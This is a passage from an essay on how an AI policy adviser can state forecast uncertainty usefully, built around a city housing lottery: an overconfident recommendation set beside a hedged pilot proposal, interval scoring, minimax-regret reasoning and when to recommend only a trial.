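> Replace the separate draws with a single ranked application in January. The new system is mathematically proven to be fair. It will raise acceptance of first offers from 60 to 80 per cent and cut empty housing by 200 months a year.

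The same adviser could have written:

> I recommend testing the ranked form on half of the flats for six months before deciding whether to switch the whole city, rather than switching in January. Each household gets one random number, and when its turn comes it receives the highest building on its list that still has a free flat. A household therefore cannot gain in that draw by ranking buildings dishonestly, provided that it may list all of them. This does not prove that the system is fair, and it does not cover households that refuse a flat in order to try again next year. If everybody used the form, between 48 and 80 per cent would accept their first offer, compared with 60 per cent now. The change could save 200 months of empty housing a year or add 120. This range assumes that people who avoided the form last year are no keener to accept than those who chose it. A forecast of at least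 68 per cent would also require the form to put nobody off, which no one has tested. The forecast leaves out charities that fill in many forms and may give all their clients the same ranking, building managers who steer applicants away, and households that list only the most popular buildings. The test would divide both the applicants and the vacant flats into two equal groups at random, with about 250 flats in each group becoming free in six months. I forecast 58 to 78 per cent acceptance in the group using the form, with 90 per cent confidence. I recommend pausing if acceptance is 12 percentage points lower with the form than without it after 100 offers in each group. If it is no higher after six months, this advice was probably wrong. The test would almost certainly detect a rise to 80 per cent, but would miss a rise to 68 per cent about half the time. If the city went back, it would use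 the old draws for the next vacancies, and households would keep any flat they had accepted.

In the second version, the adviser asks for permission to run a pilot rather than the citywide rollout proposed in the first. It also gives the housing office some work to do, such as telephoning a few charities before the pilot begins. A harmless form would trigger the pause rule about 4 per cent of the time, but a pause causes little disruption.

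The first version's mistake about fairness is easy to miss. The proof shows only that honest ranking is safe. The city's residents and their representatives should decide whether a lottery is fairer than giving flats to the households in most need.

### Would anyone read it?

Manski repeats a story in which an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replied that ranges were for cattle. Busy officials may skip a statement of limits just as quickly, and the experiment on medical questions shows that even people who read a warning may trust a wrong answer. A caveat is worst placed where ignoring it is the default, as it would have been with SweetREX's recommendations to delete regulations.

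People have good reason to skip a warning that appears on every answer, since it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. A caveat is harder to ignore when a decision depends on it. If the software that runs the housing lottery pauses at the threshold given in the caveat, the caveat works even if the director of housing never reads it. A department could also refuse to consider any proposal without a stated result that would show it was wrong.

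Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a number with a range around it reduced people's trust only slightly, which may reassure politicians who fear that admitting doubt will lose them the public's trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Saying in words that there was some uncertainty reduced trust more, which is another reason to prefer numbers.

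An adviser that hedges can still be useful if its forecasts can be proved wrong. "Results may vary" fits any outcome, so it deserves the objection that hedging is useless or just a way to avoid blame. A forecast that acceptance will be between 58 and 78 per cent can turn out to be wrong, and the city can score it. Under one standard rule for ranges meant to hold 90 per cent of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus 20 points for every point by which the result falls outside it. If acceptance turns out to be 70 per cent, the forecast's penalty is 20, while a range of 0 to 100 gets 100. At 55 per cent, the forecast misses by 3 points and its penalty is 80, which is still lower than 100. At 50 per cent, its penalty is 180. An adviser can therefore keep its average penalty low only by giving ranges that are as narrow as its knowledge allows and no narrower.

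A range can also lead to a clear decision. One decision rule Manski has applied to ranges is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the shortfall compared with the best choice in hindsight. If acceptance with the form could be anywhere from 48 to 80 per cent, using it everywhere could turn out 12 points worse than keeping the old draws, while rejecting it could turn out 20 points worse than adopting it. Using it for half of the flats limits the worst-case regret to 10 points. Using it for 62.5 per cent would reduce that to the minimum of 7.5 points, but two equal groups are simpler to run and compare. An official would therefore have a reason to split the flats even if the test taught them nothing.

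### When to recommend only a test

An AI adviser should decline to recommend full adoption when it cannot rule out serious harm, the government could not undo that harm, and a test could reveal it first. It should also decline if the case for the proposal depends on an unchecked assumption that would be easy to check. If an official still demands a yes or no, the adviser can answer "not yet" and explain what would change its answer. Giving in to the pressure would be the same fault as agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

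Suppose the city asks whether to sell the flats and give poor households rent vouchers instead. Vouchers might let families live nearer to work. But landlords could raise rents once thousands of tenants had more to spend, and the city probably couldn't buy the buildings back at the price it sold them for. The adviser should not recommend the sale based on a forecast.

An AI adviser that cannot predict the effects of housing vouchers can still do most of the work needed to measure them. It could design a trial that offers vouchers to randomly chosen households while the city keeps its buildings, and vary the share of tenants with vouchers between neighbourhoods to see whether rents rise. It could calculate how many households the trial needs, publish its forecast in advance and suggest ways landlords might exploit the scheme. It should also point out that a trial with a few hundred vouchers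 would not show what happens to rents when every poor household in the city has one.

The adviser should not refuse to help altogether, because the city might then sell the flats without a trial. But it also should not demand a trial for every change. If the city only wants to move the lottery's closing date by a week, the adviser should recommend the change and say how to reverse it.

For some questions, such as how a new electoral system would work, no test could settle the answer in advance. In these cases, the adviser should say so plainly and describe who would gain and who would lose under each option, without recommending one.
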